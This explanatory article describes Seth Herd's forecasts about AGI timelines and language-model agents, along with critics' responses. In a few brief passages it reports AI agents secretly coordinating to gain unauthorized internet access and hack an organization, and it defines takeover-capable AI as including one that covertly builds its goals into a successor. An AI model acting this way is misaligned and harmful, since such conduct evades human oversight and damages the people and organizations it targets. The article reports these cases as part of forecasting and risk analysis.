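# Seth Herd's views on AGI timelines and the LLM-agent path to AGI

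## Who Seth Herd is and what the forecast is about

Seth Herd is a former computational neuroscientist who now works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Since April 2023, Herd has argued that the most likely form of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a language model agent. Such an agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-trained neural network behind ChatGPT, with added software that lets it pursue goals, remember and learn. Herd thinks such a system could arrive soon, considers the outcome too uncertain to predict, and gives humanity about even odds of long-term survival.

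The newest full account of this view is *My research agenda and work*, which Herd posted in June 2026. In it, Herd estimates a 50% to 90% probability that the first AI able to seize control from humans will be an advanced LLM with extra cognitive faculties. The alternative Herd takes most seriously comes from Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who expects a more brain-like system that learns mainly by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards).

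### From brain models to alignment

Herd entered a PhD program in 1999, finished in 2006 and stayed in the same laboratory, under the neuroscientist Randy O'Reilly, until 2022. (Herd gives the end date as mid-2022 in the June 2026 post, but as the end of that year on the profile page at LessWrong, the online forum where most of this work appears.) To find out why human thought works as it does, the laboratory built small neural networks that imitated parts of the brain. Herd's dissertation was on visual search, and the later work covered executive function (the ability to direct one's own thinking), episodic memory (memory for particular experiences) and decision-making.

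Much of this work concerned why people think through a hard problem one thought at a time even though neurons work in parallel. Herd's explanation is that neurons representing the current thought tire and stop firing, and a related pattern takes over, so the brain drifts from thought to thought without effort. In addition to this drift, a system selects "internal actions", such as what to attend to next. Herd describes this system as a rough copy of the circuits that select movements. A 2013 paper with Herd as first author used a set of small models to show how brain systems could select useful next thoughts in this way, and a 2021 paper on decision-making extended the theory.

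Herd began worrying about AGI around 2004, after encountering the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Herd held back fuller theories of human thought in case they helped someone build a dangerous machine. Herd published a co-authored paper on AGI safety in 2016 and, in 2018, a book chapter on how intelligent agents' goals change. After leaving the laboratory, Herd began working on alignment full-time. As of September 2026, Herd's profile lists a research fellowship at the Astera Institute, which also funds the work.

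This career shaped Herd's forecast, which starts by comparing an LLM with a human, part by part, to see what is missing. In Herd's account, human intelligence comes from several brain systems that make each other more useful. An LLM resembles only some of them, roughly the language areas of the cortex, but with far more knowledge. It lacks good counterparts to others, chiefly episodic memory and executive function, and Herd predicts that developers will fill these gaps. Herd grants that a machine could do complex thinking in a quite different way, but sees LLMs following the same basic strategy as the brain, one step of thought after another.

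The faculties that Herd finds missing are the ones Herd spent two decades studying, which may reflect expertise or a habit of seeing one's own subject everywhere. Herd considers this research career relevant to the forecast but admits to being biased about that, writing of the work on serial thought in June 2026, "I think it's interesting, but I'm pretty biased!" Herd has also studied bias, working from 2011 to 2014 on a program about bias in intelligence analysis for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In a May 2026 essay on confirmation bias, Herd argues that it leaves everyone in the field somewhere between a little and a lot overconfident about alignment and the effects of AI. Herd also points out that knowing about the bias doesn't cure it.

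Some of Herd's experience counts against the forecast. A commenter on *Real AGI*, Herd's September 2024 post defining AGI, objected that joining AI subsystems is harder than Herd implied. Herd, who had worked on two large projects of that kind, agreed that it had been "a nightmare", but argued that an LLM changes the job because a component with general intelligence is much better at controlling the other components and using what they send back. On this point, the forecast depends on a property of LLMs and gets little support from the brain research.

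### What a language model agent is

An LLM on its own responds to a prompt and stops. The user has a goal, writes the prompt, judges the answer, and either tries again or moves on. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (April 2023), Herd points out that the user is acting as the model's executive function. In a language model agent, software takes over that role.

Auto-GPT and Baby AGI, two programs of spring 2023 that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4, were the first well-known examples, and they prompted Herd's first statement of the forecast, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. Suppose a user of Auto-GPT wants a one-page comparison of hairbrushes. The loop runs like this:

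1. The user types the goal in plain English.
2. The program inserts the goal into a ready-made prompt that tells the LLM to split it into subtasks. The LLM returns a list: find reviews, choose five brushes, write the page.
3. The program takes the first subtask and calls the LLM again for the next action. The LLM returns a web search and the words to search for.
4. The program runs the search and feeds the resulting pages to the LLM, which summarizes them. The program saves the summary.
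5. The program calls the LLM once more, this time to judge whether the subtask is complete. If it isn't, the program makes another attempt, with the failure now part of the prompt.
6. If it is, the program moves to the next subtask, and the cycle repeats until the page is done.

The same LLM serves as planner, worker and checker, and only the prompt changes between roles. The saved summaries act as a crude memory. Before a new call, the program searches them for passages close in meaning to the task and pastes the matches into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. HuggingGPT, a project from the same months, widened the choice of tools in the third step. Its prompts described outside programs, such as ones that recognize objects in images, and gave one to 40 examples of how to call them. This was enough for the LLM to use the programs, though not reliably.

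Herd was unimpressed by the results. Auto-GPT had done little useful work, often went in circles, and lost track of its task in a way that reminded Herd of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex. But Herd was impressed by how little effort the programs had taken. Baby AGI took about three days to make, and GPT-4 wrote the code. Herd reasoned that if programs made so quickly could plan and check themselves at all, serious effort would produce much better ones. Herd has since called the early focus on such wrappers "largely wrong about speed and ordering". Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex still use the same loop. They keep lists of plans and subgoals and put the current goal back into the prompt at intervals, and Herd regards them as an early form of the systems in the forecast.

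Herd uses several names for these systems, the oldest of which is "agentized LLM". LessWrong's topic page *Language model cognitive architecture*, which Herd last edited in September 2024, uses its title as a synonym for "language model agent". Herd keeps both terms because "agent" emphasizes the pursuit of goals, while "cognitive architecture" emphasizes how much the builders have added to the LLM. The latter term comes from psychology, where it means a computer model of the mind as a set of cooperating parts.

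### What counts as AGI

Herd has attached estimates to several different kinds of AI, and a date means little until one knows which kind it is for.

In April 2023 Herd already considered "AGI" too loose a term, because GPT-4 was useful for a wide range of tasks and so met one common definition. In a footnote to *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, he suggested "x-risk AI" instead, short for existential-risk AI, meaning a system with "a good chance of ending us". This term classifies systems by danger rather than capability, so two people could agree on every technical fact about a system and still disagree about whether it was x-risk AI, because one trusted its safeguards more. Herd expected memory and planning to bring the models of 2023 closer to x-risk AI, but not all the way there.

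By November 2023 Herd was looking for a definition based on ability. *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”* begins with the complaint that “AGI” once implied agency and self-improvement but had come to mean any AI with skills in many domains. Herd proposed the word “sapience” for AI that can teach itself anything. In the post's example, a person hears about the platypus for the first time, pictures the animal, notices that the picture leaves its size open or that fur and eggs seem an odd combination, and then asks a question or changes the picture. An AI that could test and repair its knowledge this way could do so for any subject, including its own thinking. When a commenter saw no need for a new term, Herd answered that an AI that tells planners how to improve a city differs from an AI with the goal of improving the city, because the second would have a reason to acquire computing power and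 to keep people from interfering.

In the same month, Herd gave Elon University a forecast for "real, self-aware, agentic, self-improving AGI", which is close to sapience plus self-improvement. The forecast appears in Imagining the Digital Future's *The impacts of narrow AI will be mostly beneficial*.

Herd settled on the name "Real AGI" in September 2024, with "Real" standing for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". Reasoning means that the system can think longer to get a more accurate answer, and reflection means that it can think about its own thinking. "Entity" suggests a whole mind instead of a tool. Autonomy means that the system acts without close direction and sets its own subgoals, and learning means that it keeps learning from experience while in use. One commenter thought the definition coherent but advised Herd to drop "AGI" because the term already had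 too many meanings.

That definition doesn't set a level of skill, unlike a test that other people in the debate prefer, which is whether AI can do 95% of remote jobs (work a person can do entirely through a computer). Herd expects real AGI to fall short of that test when it first appears.

A company puts a hypothetical AI agent to work on data entry, a job Herd discusses in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025). In its first week, the agent keeps swapping two fields on a form. A supervisor points this out once, and the agent stores the correction and checks for the error from then on. It also notices other recurring mistakes by itself and works out rules for them. When the company moves it to invoices, it reads the manual, sets itself practice cases and becomes passable. The agent reasons, reflects, acts on its own and learns, so it is real AGI by Herd's definition.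 But it may need months to learn what a new clerk learns in two weeks, and it has not begun on contract law, animation or tax advice. It would fail at nearly all remote jobs. Herd allows that such an agent might take years to get from meeting his definition to handling the whole range of remote jobs, if its memory and learning stayed clumsier than a person's.

Herd compares an LLM without lasting memory to an office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never gets better at the job. With enough knowledge and very good instructions, such a model might handle a large share of remote work and still not be real AGI. In one exchange about timelines, Herd and a sceptic came to think their views might be fairly similar once they distinguished learning from performance.

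The 50% to 90% estimate of June 2026 is for a different kind of system, takeover-capable AI, which Herd defines as AI that could take control of society from humans. He prefers the term because people use "AGI" and "transformative AI" for many systems that could not do this. Unlike x-risk AI, it is defined by whether the system could succeed if it tried, not by how likely it is to try. The definition also covers an AI that takes control indirectly, by secretly building its own goals into a stronger successor, as happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The data-entry agent would not qualify, but an AI that did research inside one laboratory therefore might, even if it was still useless at most remote jobs.

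### Where the estimates come from

Herd's estimates are personal judgments spread across posts, a profile page and many comments. The posts are the most reliable source because they are dated and often include a note on Herd's confidence. The first opens with "head spinning, suddenly unsure of everything in alignment", and Herd wrote it quickly, on too little sleep, as a list of ten reasons. Even a single post can mix material from different periods. The first ends with a later, undated review of how the predictions had fared, which mentions models released in late 2024.

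Herd revises the profile page without dating the changes. It describes a September 2025 post as "my latest thinking", so that sentence can't be older than that month, but the even-odds estimate of survival on the same page may be older. Several of Herd's other numbers come from comments written as quick replies to other people, and they deserve less weight than figures in a long post such as the one from June 2026.

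Herd has also left things out on purpose. In the discussion under *Real AGI*, Herd declined to describe a promising improvement to episodic memory, for fear of speeding up its development, and mentioned inside information that another type of learning was "working very well in at least one project". Outsiders can't check either claim, and both matter for estimating how soon the missing parts might arrive. Herd had withheld the unpublished brain theories too, but by June 2026 no longer thought they could speed anyone up, because LLMs had left the brain-like approaches behind. That month's post summarizes the theories.

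## The abilities Herd thinks language models lack, and how they could be added

Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thought (System 1) from slow, deliberate thought (System 2). In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd described GPT-4 as a "better-than-human System 1" that would benefit greatly from an added System 2. GPT-4 could appear to pursue goals and check its logic, but so can a skilled person acting from habit. Herd's rough test for executive function was whether a person would have to stop and think, or deliberately turn their attention elsewhere. He doubted that LLMs had a direct equivalent of either, though he said the distinction was fuzzy and LLMs probably had some limited version.

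One early technique, Recursive Criticism and Improvement, suggested that adding some of the missing abilities might take little software. A script gives the LLM a problem, asks it to find the errors in its answer, and then asks for a new answer. Herd says this improved performance dramatically without changing the model.

### Executive function and memory

Auto-GPT's loop already split a goal into subtasks and judged the results. Herd thought a few more prompts could supply much of what it lacked. The program could prompt the LLM to check whether the agent's recent steps seemed repetitive. It could put the long-term goal back into the context window every so often to keep the agent from losing track of it. It could also prompt the LLM to choose between rephrasing a request, trying a different tool and asking a human for help when a tool returned nonsense.

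In human episodic memory, when something in the present resembles part of a past experience, the hippocampus brings back the rest. Auto-GPT searches its saved summaries in a similar way, by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. Herd thought a good memory would also keep the context window free of clutter, which would help because GPT-4 seemed to make better use of a short, relevant prompt than of a full window.

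Herd's example of how the two abilities help each other is an agent that tries to order a hairbrush and fails. Searching its memory for anything like the whole situation would return everything to do with hairbrushes, most of it useless, so the program first calls the LLM to identify the difficult part of the task. If the shop's website rejected the order, the program searches for earlier orders on similar websites, whatever the agent was buying, and may find one where it got past the same kind of form. If the agent never found a hairbrush, the search should look for hairbrushes, and it may turn up a page that used another name for them or showed only a picture.

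An agent that has failed to order a hairbrush may need different memories in different cases, and executive function makes memory more useful by choosing what to search for. Memory in turn gives executive function a strategy that has worked before. Herd expected the combination to help in social situations too, where an agent could recall past dealings with a person and identify what that person wanted. It might also produce new ideas, if the program searched on different aspects of a problem and then asked the LLM which results were worth pursuing.

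### Decisions, senses and tools

A person who needs to cross a rickety bridge may first spend some time imagining what could happen and recalling other bridges. An LLM of 2023 couldn't do that on its own, because it had to decide in a single pass. It couldn't even recognize that the decision was important enough to deserve more thought.

Herd gives a toy rule for how an agent could do better, with the LLM supplying the numbers. The program subtracts the risk from the expected reward and adds the time pressure. If the total is below five, it predicts the outcome again and revises its estimates. Say the agent rates the reward for crossing a bridge at 7, the risk at 4 and the time pressure at 1. The total is 4, so it predicts again, recalls a bridge that looked just as bad but held, and lowers the risk to 1. The total is now 7, so it crosses. If the estimates stay poor, it considers another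 option, and once time pressure passes ten, it returns to its main goal and looks for a plan that doesn't require this decision. Herd admits this may sound "insanely arbitrary" but thinks people make all their complex decisions in a similar way.

Memory also helps with planning. If the agent stores each step it imagined on the way to its chosen option, those steps already form a plan. An LLM can summarize them into a few large chunks, much as people do when they plan, and retrieve the details from memory when it is time to act.

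Herd expected others to give agents senses and tools by extending HuggingGPT's method of describing outside programs in the prompt. An agent could use one program to draw a scene and another to interpret the drawing, which would give it a crude form of imagination. It might also search the web for new tools and learn how to call them by reading their documentation. Some tools would add abilities that people lack, as the calculation service Wolfram Alpha had already done for ChatGPT.

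All of this assumes that the parts can work together by exchanging English text and simple software commands. Brain systems exchange far richer signals. Herd thought text and commands would be enough for "a good deal of cognitive work", but in April 2023 little evidence supported this beyond a few demonstrations. He acknowledged that the memories of Auto-GPT and Baby AGI were largely untested.

### Better models or better scaffolding

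Since one LLM does the planning, the checking and the choosing of memories, a better LLM improves every part at once, so scaling (training larger models on more data) and scaffolding complement each other. Scaling can also make a scaffold unnecessary, because a new model may do in one step what the scaffold needed ten calls to do. In 2023 Herd called it "quite possible" that continued work on large models would eclipse the scaffolding approach. Each call also took time and money, which might push developers toward systems that think in parallel or without words.

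Herd doubted that the added parts could turn the models of 2023 into x-risk AI, so at that point he claimed only that they would speed up progress. One reason he expected this was that a scaffold, unlike a frontier model, is cheap to build, so individuals and small companies could contribute.

Around the end of 2024 Herd made a shorter and bolder argument. By then OpenAI had released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Herd credited LLMs with excellent language, general knowledge and working memory, but thought they still had almost no episodic memory, no agency, poor executive function, little ability to carry out long tasks and no continuous learning. Herd argued that most of these missing abilities were either trivial to add or would follow from the rest.

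Of the missing abilities, Herd considered agency the trivial one to add. A program only has to keep prompting the LLM to act as an agent working toward a certain goal with certain tools. Herd called the gap between a good question-answerer and an effective agent "almost completely illusory".

Long tasks seem harder because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never checks its work will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Herd replies that people aren't that reliable either, but they check their work often and fix the mistakes they find. If the agent caught and fixed nine errors in ten, its success rate would rise to about 90% without it getting any better at individual steps. On this view, a long task mostly requires executive function to check the work and episodic memory to keep track of what has been done.

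Herd thinks continuous learning could be added in a similar way. Once a system can store anything new, it can use its general intelligence to decide what is worth storing. It could store this in a database of experiences, in a very long context window or through further training on selected material. Herd expected several clumsy methods to improve together. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, replied that turning a prototype into something robust often takes years.

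The arithmetic for long tasks depends on how well the agent checks its own work. If it tends to miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes, checking adds little. Much of Herd's later work on capabilities deals with this weakness or with the lack of lasting memory.

### Memory, metacognition and continual learning

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025), Herd described three kinds of memory that already worked in LLM agents. An agent can summarize the state of its task to save space in the context window, which resembles human working memory. It can store and retrieve past inputs and outputs, as Auto-GPT did, though retrieval gets slower and less accurate as the store grows. Its developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new facts and skills. Fine-tuning is closest to how people acquire general knowledge and habits, but it takes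 time and can damage what the model already knows. Herd thought all three could improve without a breakthrough.

Herd had been puzzled that agents did not already learn on the job. After looking into agent projects, he concluded that the agents weren't competent enough to manage their own memories. Their developers decided what the agents should learn. The abilities that were supposed to strengthen each other could evidently also hold each other back, and Herd conceded that agent development was "facing more challenges than I initially feared".

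In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (February 2026), Herd addressed that incompetence. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as deciding to double-check a sum after working it out. Much of the skill is remembering to do this at the right moment. Herd thinks people overlook metacognitive skills because practice has made them automatic. LLMs may learn them poorly for a related reason. All written text shows grammar and much of it shows reasoning, but writers seldom describe how they managed that reasoning.

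The main evidence comes from a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, which compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent much more of their effort directing their own thinking, and their reasoning was shorter. The models often rechecked claims they had already verified. They sometimes showed the useful habits, but failed to use them when a problem needed them. Herd takes this to mean that large gains would be easy to achieve.

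The study gives less support to scaffolding. When the researchers prompted models to use the kind of thinking that most helped on a given problem, the prompts hurt performance almost as often as they improved it. They tended to hurt weaker models more, and the researchers didn't try them on the strongest model. Training looks more promising in another study Herd cites, which tested a method called Double-Checker. Reasoning models often repeated the same error when asked to criticize their own work, so rechecking didn't help in those cases. A modest amount of training on good critiques, combined with repeated rounds of revision, greatly improved their results on difficult math problems.

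Mathematics, however, has answers that a program can check. A commenter predicted that better metacognition would reduce errors a lot in coding but only slightly in conversation, where training rewards answers that people like. Herd agreed this could happen but expected many of the skills to carry over, because working out what a task requires is useful almost everywhere.

In the same post, Herd changed his mind about memory and was no longer sure that an AI needs continual learning to reach human level or to speed up AI research substantially. An AI without continual learning wouldn't be real AGI by his definition, but it could still be dangerous.

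In June 2026 Herd joined six other researchers in a series of posts about continual learning. Subramani, Arike and colleagues ask in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* how agents might acquire it and what would follow. They count an agent as a good continual learner if it keeps changing during use, gains new abilities efficiently and doesn't lose old ones. The changes can affect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its context window, its stored memories, its scaffold or its tools. They think some kinds of learning probably require changes to the weights, because LLMs handle many interrelated new ideas badly when those ideas appear only in the context window. If a model had been trained only on old books, for example, retraining it on modern science would probably work much better than putting a modern library in its prompt.

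### What has changed in the products

Executive function, one of the abilities on Herd's 2023 list, has improved a great deal, mostly because of model training. Early scaffolds such as "tree of thought" made a model explore several lines of reasoning. Herd left them out of the February 2026 review of research because models trained to reason had largely superseded them. Current models also take in images directly, whereas HuggingGPT had to send them to another program. Herd was right about which abilities developers would add but put too much weight on software outside the model.

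Scaffolding has done more for memory. In April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT better access to a user's earlier conversations. Gwern, a writer on AI who commented under Herd's memory post, concluded that the feature worked by retrieval plus a written summary of the user. Gwern's reason was that ChatGPT either knew a fact from another conversation or didn't, whereas retraining would have left it with vaguer recollections. Gwern noticed no clear big benefit from the feature.

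Coding agents have gone further by keeping files of instructions and skills that persist between sessions, which they can add to themselves. *Perspectives on continual learning*, the June 2026 post in the series that collects experts' opinions, includes a report by the policy writer Dean Ball on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While planning a new project, the model looked through Ball's old ones, found a problem that a dataset had caused two months earlier, and allowed for it. This is much like the hairbrush example. Scaffolding and training both contributed, since the model needed the stored files and the ability to use them.

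Developers have also started to update the weights. The company Cursor retrains its coding model on user data as often as every five hours. But models still mostly lack the human ability to get steadily better at a job. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests agents on series of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. The tasks in a series share a hidden pattern, such as an opponent's strategy, which an agent can learn only by remembering earlier attempts. Even agents with dedicated memory systems had room to improve, and they often read too much into what they had just seen. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Andrew Lampinen also thinks people are still better than AI at learning continually.

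### Whether this route comes first

In March 2025, after a conference where few alignment researchers seemed to be working on LLM agents in particular, Herd asked on LessWrong what they expected instead. *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?* (Herd, 2025) put the chance that they will at "maybe around 60%". Caleb Biddulph, who had been at the same conference, thought most people there already agreed with Herd. He also asked what a dangerous agent without an LLM would look like. Google DeepMind's SIMA, which acts in video games, still has to understand instructions in English. Its AlphaProof, which proves theorems, started from an LLM and has no obvious reason to pursue goals outside mathematics.

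Herd's category is very broad, which is part of the difficulty. It includes any agent whose model has had substantial training on human language, with a lot of scaffolding or hardly any. This makes the forecast safer than the one from 2023, because Herd will still have been right about the route if training supplies every missing ability and scaffolds fall out of use.

Steven Byrnes offers a real alternative. *Perspectives on continual learning* summarizes Byrnes's account, in which about 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, while the rest is built in and steers the learning with drives such as curiosity. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, a revision of Byrnes's series, keeps this picture and traces all human motivation back to the built-in part. An AI designed this way would learn throughout its lifetime, as people do, with no separate training phase. Byrnes considers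 it much more likely than not that someone will build such a system, and doesn't believe that developers can modify LLM training to produce real continual learning.

Even if Byrnes is right about that, Herd could still be right about what comes first. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that developers have little reason to switch while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalled, they would try the alternatives they already had. Herd's forecast depends on whether an AI could take over without learning the way people do. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the March 2025 question, suggested that reliable agents might carry on AI research by known methods even if they lacked important abilities, such as generating novel ideas, and develop those abilities later. Nesov added that the same gaps might make them slower than human researchers. If LLM agents did get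 that far, they might build Byrnes's kind of system themselves.

Thane Ruthenis objects more fundamentally that LLMs lack the general intelligence Herd wants to build on. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argues that LLMs do well on problems close to ones in their training data and much worse on others that look almost the same to a person. He says reinforcement learning will make them reliable at certain tasks, especially where answers are easy to check, but won't teach them to stay on course through a long and unfamiliar problem. Herd was impressed that a program as crude as Auto-GPT could plan at all, but Ruthenis thinks that if LLMs had any real capacity for agency, even Auto-GPT would have brought it out. He also thinks the increasingly elaborate scaffolds built since then have achieved almost nothing.

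They also disagree about judgment. LLMs can produce good ideas but often can't tell them from bad ones, which Byrnes calls a lack of "discernment". Herd replies that people aren't very good at this either when they think quickly, but get by with deliberate strategies that an agent could learn. Ruthenis thinks this problem has looked easy to fix since GPT-3.5 at the latest, yet nobody has fixed it.

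Ruthenis made one explicit exception, saying that the other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics. In the comments on the post, Ruthenis also left about a 20% chance that someone could assemble a self-improving system out of LLMs. AI can now solve major problems in mathematics, as Terence Tao and other Fields medalists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), and coding agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs handle little beyond variations on their training data. But mathematics and coding are easier to check than most work, because a computer can check a proof or run a program. Ruthenis's doubts about work that is harder to check, such as deciding which research is worth doing, have held up better, and Herd also has the least evidence that metacognitive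 training will work there.

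## How soon Herd expects AGI, and how the estimate has changed

Around the end of 2024, Herd predicted that real AGI, a system that acts on its own and can learn anything new, would arrive within five years, or by about the end of 2029. He doesn't appear to have published a newer personal estimate. His view of how quickly such systems would become powerful after they arrive has changed more. At first he thought it might take years, but he has since warned that it could take only a few months.

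### The missed prediction of 2023

Herd's first dated prediction, made in April 2023 in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, was about crude agents. He expected "an internet full of LLM-bots" thinking up and doing things "within a year". He gave no date for AGI. Although he described a world in which anyone can launch "a dumb AGI", he said only that such systems would get smarter "over the years".

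A year later, the internet was not full of such bots. Herd added a review to the post around the end of 2024, writing that progress had been "a bit slower than I expected" and giving three reasons.

Herd had expected LLMs to reason well step by step without special training. People reason this way constantly, but they seldom write enough of it down for a model to learn it from ordinary text. Developers instead had to train for it directly, as OpenAI did with o1 and Chinese companies did with R1 and QwQ.

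Agents also had trouble reading web pages. An LLM should be able to read HTML, the code behind a page, but that code is often messy on real websites. Many obvious uses for agents involved the web, so developers spent their time working around these failures. Anthropic and Google DeepMind later built agents that look at the page as an image.

Finally, developers had been more interested in improving models than in improving agents. Herd thought this was changing. Large companies were turning to agents, and he knew of small ones doing promising work in secret, so he expected progress to speed up.

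The trouble with web pages is the biggest problem of the three for Herd's method, because no comparison between LLMs and brains would have revealed it. A forecast based on a list of missing abilities can be right about every ability and still give too early a date for AGI, because it leaves out delays like this one.

The prediction roughly came true. In *So where's this AI thing going* (September 2026), an introduction to AI risk for general readers, Herd describes about a thousand agents that secretly worked together to get unauthorized internet access and hack another organization. Other agents broke into websites in May and June 2026. "Full of bots" is too vague to test exactly, but on a generous reading the prediction was about two years early.

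### Why Herd wouldn't rule out a short wait

In 2024 Herd commented on an essay about whether LLMs can reason well on unfamiliar problems, and what the answer means for timelines. He agreed that doubts about this ability lengthen the expected wait for a fully general LLM agent, but not by enough, or with enough certainty, to ignore the possibility that the wait will be very short.

Herd gave no number. He argued from the whole range of possible dates rather than the most likely one. Someone whose best guess is 2035 may still see a one-in-ten chance of AGI in 2027, and that chance deserves attention if almost nobody is preparing for it. Herd thought alignment researchers were putting too little work into the case where better models and better scaffolding together produce a competent agent fairly quickly.

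He also thought there were several ways to get around the weaknesses of LLMs, any of which might work fairly soon. If there were three, each with an independent 30% chance of succeeding in the next few years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 66%. But they probably aren't independent. If LLMs can't judge their own work, for example, every approach that relies on self-checking suffers, and the combined chance falls toward 30%.

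Herd suspected that emotion was also affecting the debate. People who think alignment is very hard will find it painful to believe that AGI is close, and may avoid the thought. He admitted that he wanted to see his theories proved right and to see impressive agents soon, but at other moments hoped that LLMs were much further from AGI than they looked.

### "Five years (or less)"

When Kaj Sotala asked on LessWrong for the best arguments for very short timelines, Herd answered that he expected real AGI within five years. He thought the missing abilities would be fairly easy to add, so people shouldn't assume that AGI requires a breakthrough. He expected unforeseen obstacles and ordinary human muddle to cause delays, but not long ones.

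Herd didn't give a probability for the five-year figure. In a follow-up comment, he guessed that even the strongest arguments for *long* timelines would support only about five years to real AGI, so five years looks closer to his upper limit than to his best guess.

Sotala replied that an idea often needs years to go from a promising demonstration to something people can rely on. Chain-of-thought prompting was a simple idea, but it took about two years to get from its publication in 2022 to o1. Many people thought self-driving cars were imminent after a 2007 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but almost two decades later Sotala still considered them basically in beta. Sotala expected this process to take anywhere from years to decades, and to take longer in fields where success is harder to define and test than it is in games, math or programming. Systems with many interacting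 parts would also be harder to test and train.

Another commenter objected that Waymo had essentially solved self-driving between 2021 and 2024, and that legal liability kept the cars off most roads. Even by that account, solving it took 14 to 17 years.

Herd thought memory for LLMs would progress faster because the model using it is already intelligent. People he knew who were building chatbots had found even a simple searchable memory useful, until it grew so large that searching it became slow. He also thought an agent that can examine its own thinking and remember what it learns could correct some of its flaws, so its designers wouldn't have to find and fix each one by hand, as the engineers of a self-driving car do. But he accepted Sotala's point about interacting parts. From the little he knew of agent projects, they did get harder to improve as they grew.

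Memory has so far taken longer than chain of thought did. More than three years after Auto-GPT's first crude version, models still mostly can't get steadily better at a job as people do. That is already longer than the two years in Sotala's example, though not nearly as long as self-driving cars have taken.

Sotala made a fuller case in April 2025, after finding that leading models failed at simple puzzles such as sliding tiles into place. Sotala expected AGI to take "at least a few breakthroughs more", but didn't claim that LLMs could never reach it. Herd answered that people generalize badly too. If psychologists teach someone a puzzle and then change its names and appearance, the person often fails to apply what they learned unless they stop and think. Models were quickly learning to stop and think, he said, and memory would let them keep the results. Sotala then tried the sliding puzzle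 on o1, which solved it by writing and running a search program.

Much of the disagreement about dates comes from this one about breakthroughs. Five years is plausible if the remaining work is ordinary engineering, which more money and more people should speed up, but the wait could be almost any length if the work needs a new idea. Herd's best evidence was that several kinds of memory already worked a little. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, from the same month, he expected them to improve alongside agents' other abilities, but he didn't say by when.

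### Why Herd held back the details

Herd had avoided making this argument in full before, because persuading a sceptic that AGI could come soon would mean explaining how to build it. In his words, "Convincing predictions are also blueprints for progress." The same worry had kept him from publishing his theories of the brain.

In the 2024 comment, Herd said he first wanted to settle whether people worried about safety should help advance LLM agents, since these might be easier to align than other kinds of AGI. He suspected that they should, but didn't want to make that decision alone, and too few people had discussed it with him in depth. On his profile page, he still says that he increasingly suspects this but hasn't helped develop such agents, because the idea hasn't had enough careful criticism.

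By the end of 2024, Herd had partly changed his mind about secrecy. He now thought the main ideas would soon be obvious to any team that thought seriously about making LLMs more useful, as a growing number of talented teams were doing. Staying silent would therefore achieve little, and alignment researchers who didn't take short timelines seriously would lose time they needed. He still offered the details of better episodic memory only by private message.

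Herd's reason for speaking up raises an awkward question about his five-year estimate. If the missing pieces were obvious to competent teams by the end of 2024, those teams have had two years to build them, and agents that learn well on the job should be close by now.

### How fast things would move after real AGI

Real AGI by Herd's definition could be bad at most jobs, so his December 2024 prediction was less dramatic than it sounds. Sotala asked how long it would take to get from an AI that "can learn new things" to one that can do 95% of remote jobs. Herd said it was hard to tell, but that without breakthroughs in memory and learning, it could take "as much as three years" for the system to do substantial work at all, and progress from there toward 95% could be slow.

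Someone could agree with Herd about every step and still have long timelines by his standards, if they only count a system as AGI once it can do most remote jobs. Suppose the first real AGI arrived at the end of 2027, well within Herd's five years. It would learn by searching stored notes and by occasional retraining, both clumsier than human learning. It might not do much useful work until the end of 2030, and it would not be able to do most remote jobs until later still.

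AI researchers call the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far above it "takeoff". In his review of the 2023 forecast, Herd summed up his position as short timelines for "subhuman AGI" and a relatively slow takeoff to "really scary superhuman stuff". He welcomed the combination because it would give people time to notice the danger while the systems were still weak.

Herd's figure of three years assumes that memory and learning improve at about the usual pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doubts that progress in learning will stay that slow. In June 2025 he put a 50% chance on AI learning on the job as well as a person by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI writes code better than any human, research will speed up so much that an advance that seems due in 2032 could come later in the same year as the superhuman coder.

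Around the end of 2025 Herd moved somewhat in this direction. In a comment he called continual learning a possible "missing piece for takeoff" because it can fill in whatever else a system lacks. He mentioned two research projects on memory and learning, Google's ReasoningBank and MIT's SEAL, which had sharp limits but added ability. He still hoped for a period in which AI learned well enough to frighten people but not well enough for a fast takeoff. He thought this fairly likely, but said the period might last only "a few months".

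In the same comment Herd came closest to giving a timeline for AI that could take over. He thought people were "probably okay" for about one more generation of LLMs, even with the memory and scaffolding he expected developers to add, though he advised against being too sure. He had looked for good counterarguments and mainly found that progress is usually slower than it theoretically could be. The other commenter also considered the next generation potentially dangerous, but mostly for reasons other than scaffolding. In that commenter's view, new servers would have enough memory to run much larger models, and AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad suggested that developers could already train a model to match the best humans in almost any narrow field and lacked only a way to automate that training.

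Herd called the comment "dashed-off", so "a few months" shouldn't count as a firm forecast. The comment does show that he had become less confident of a slow takeoff, though he still hoped for one.

### What Herd told the public in 2026

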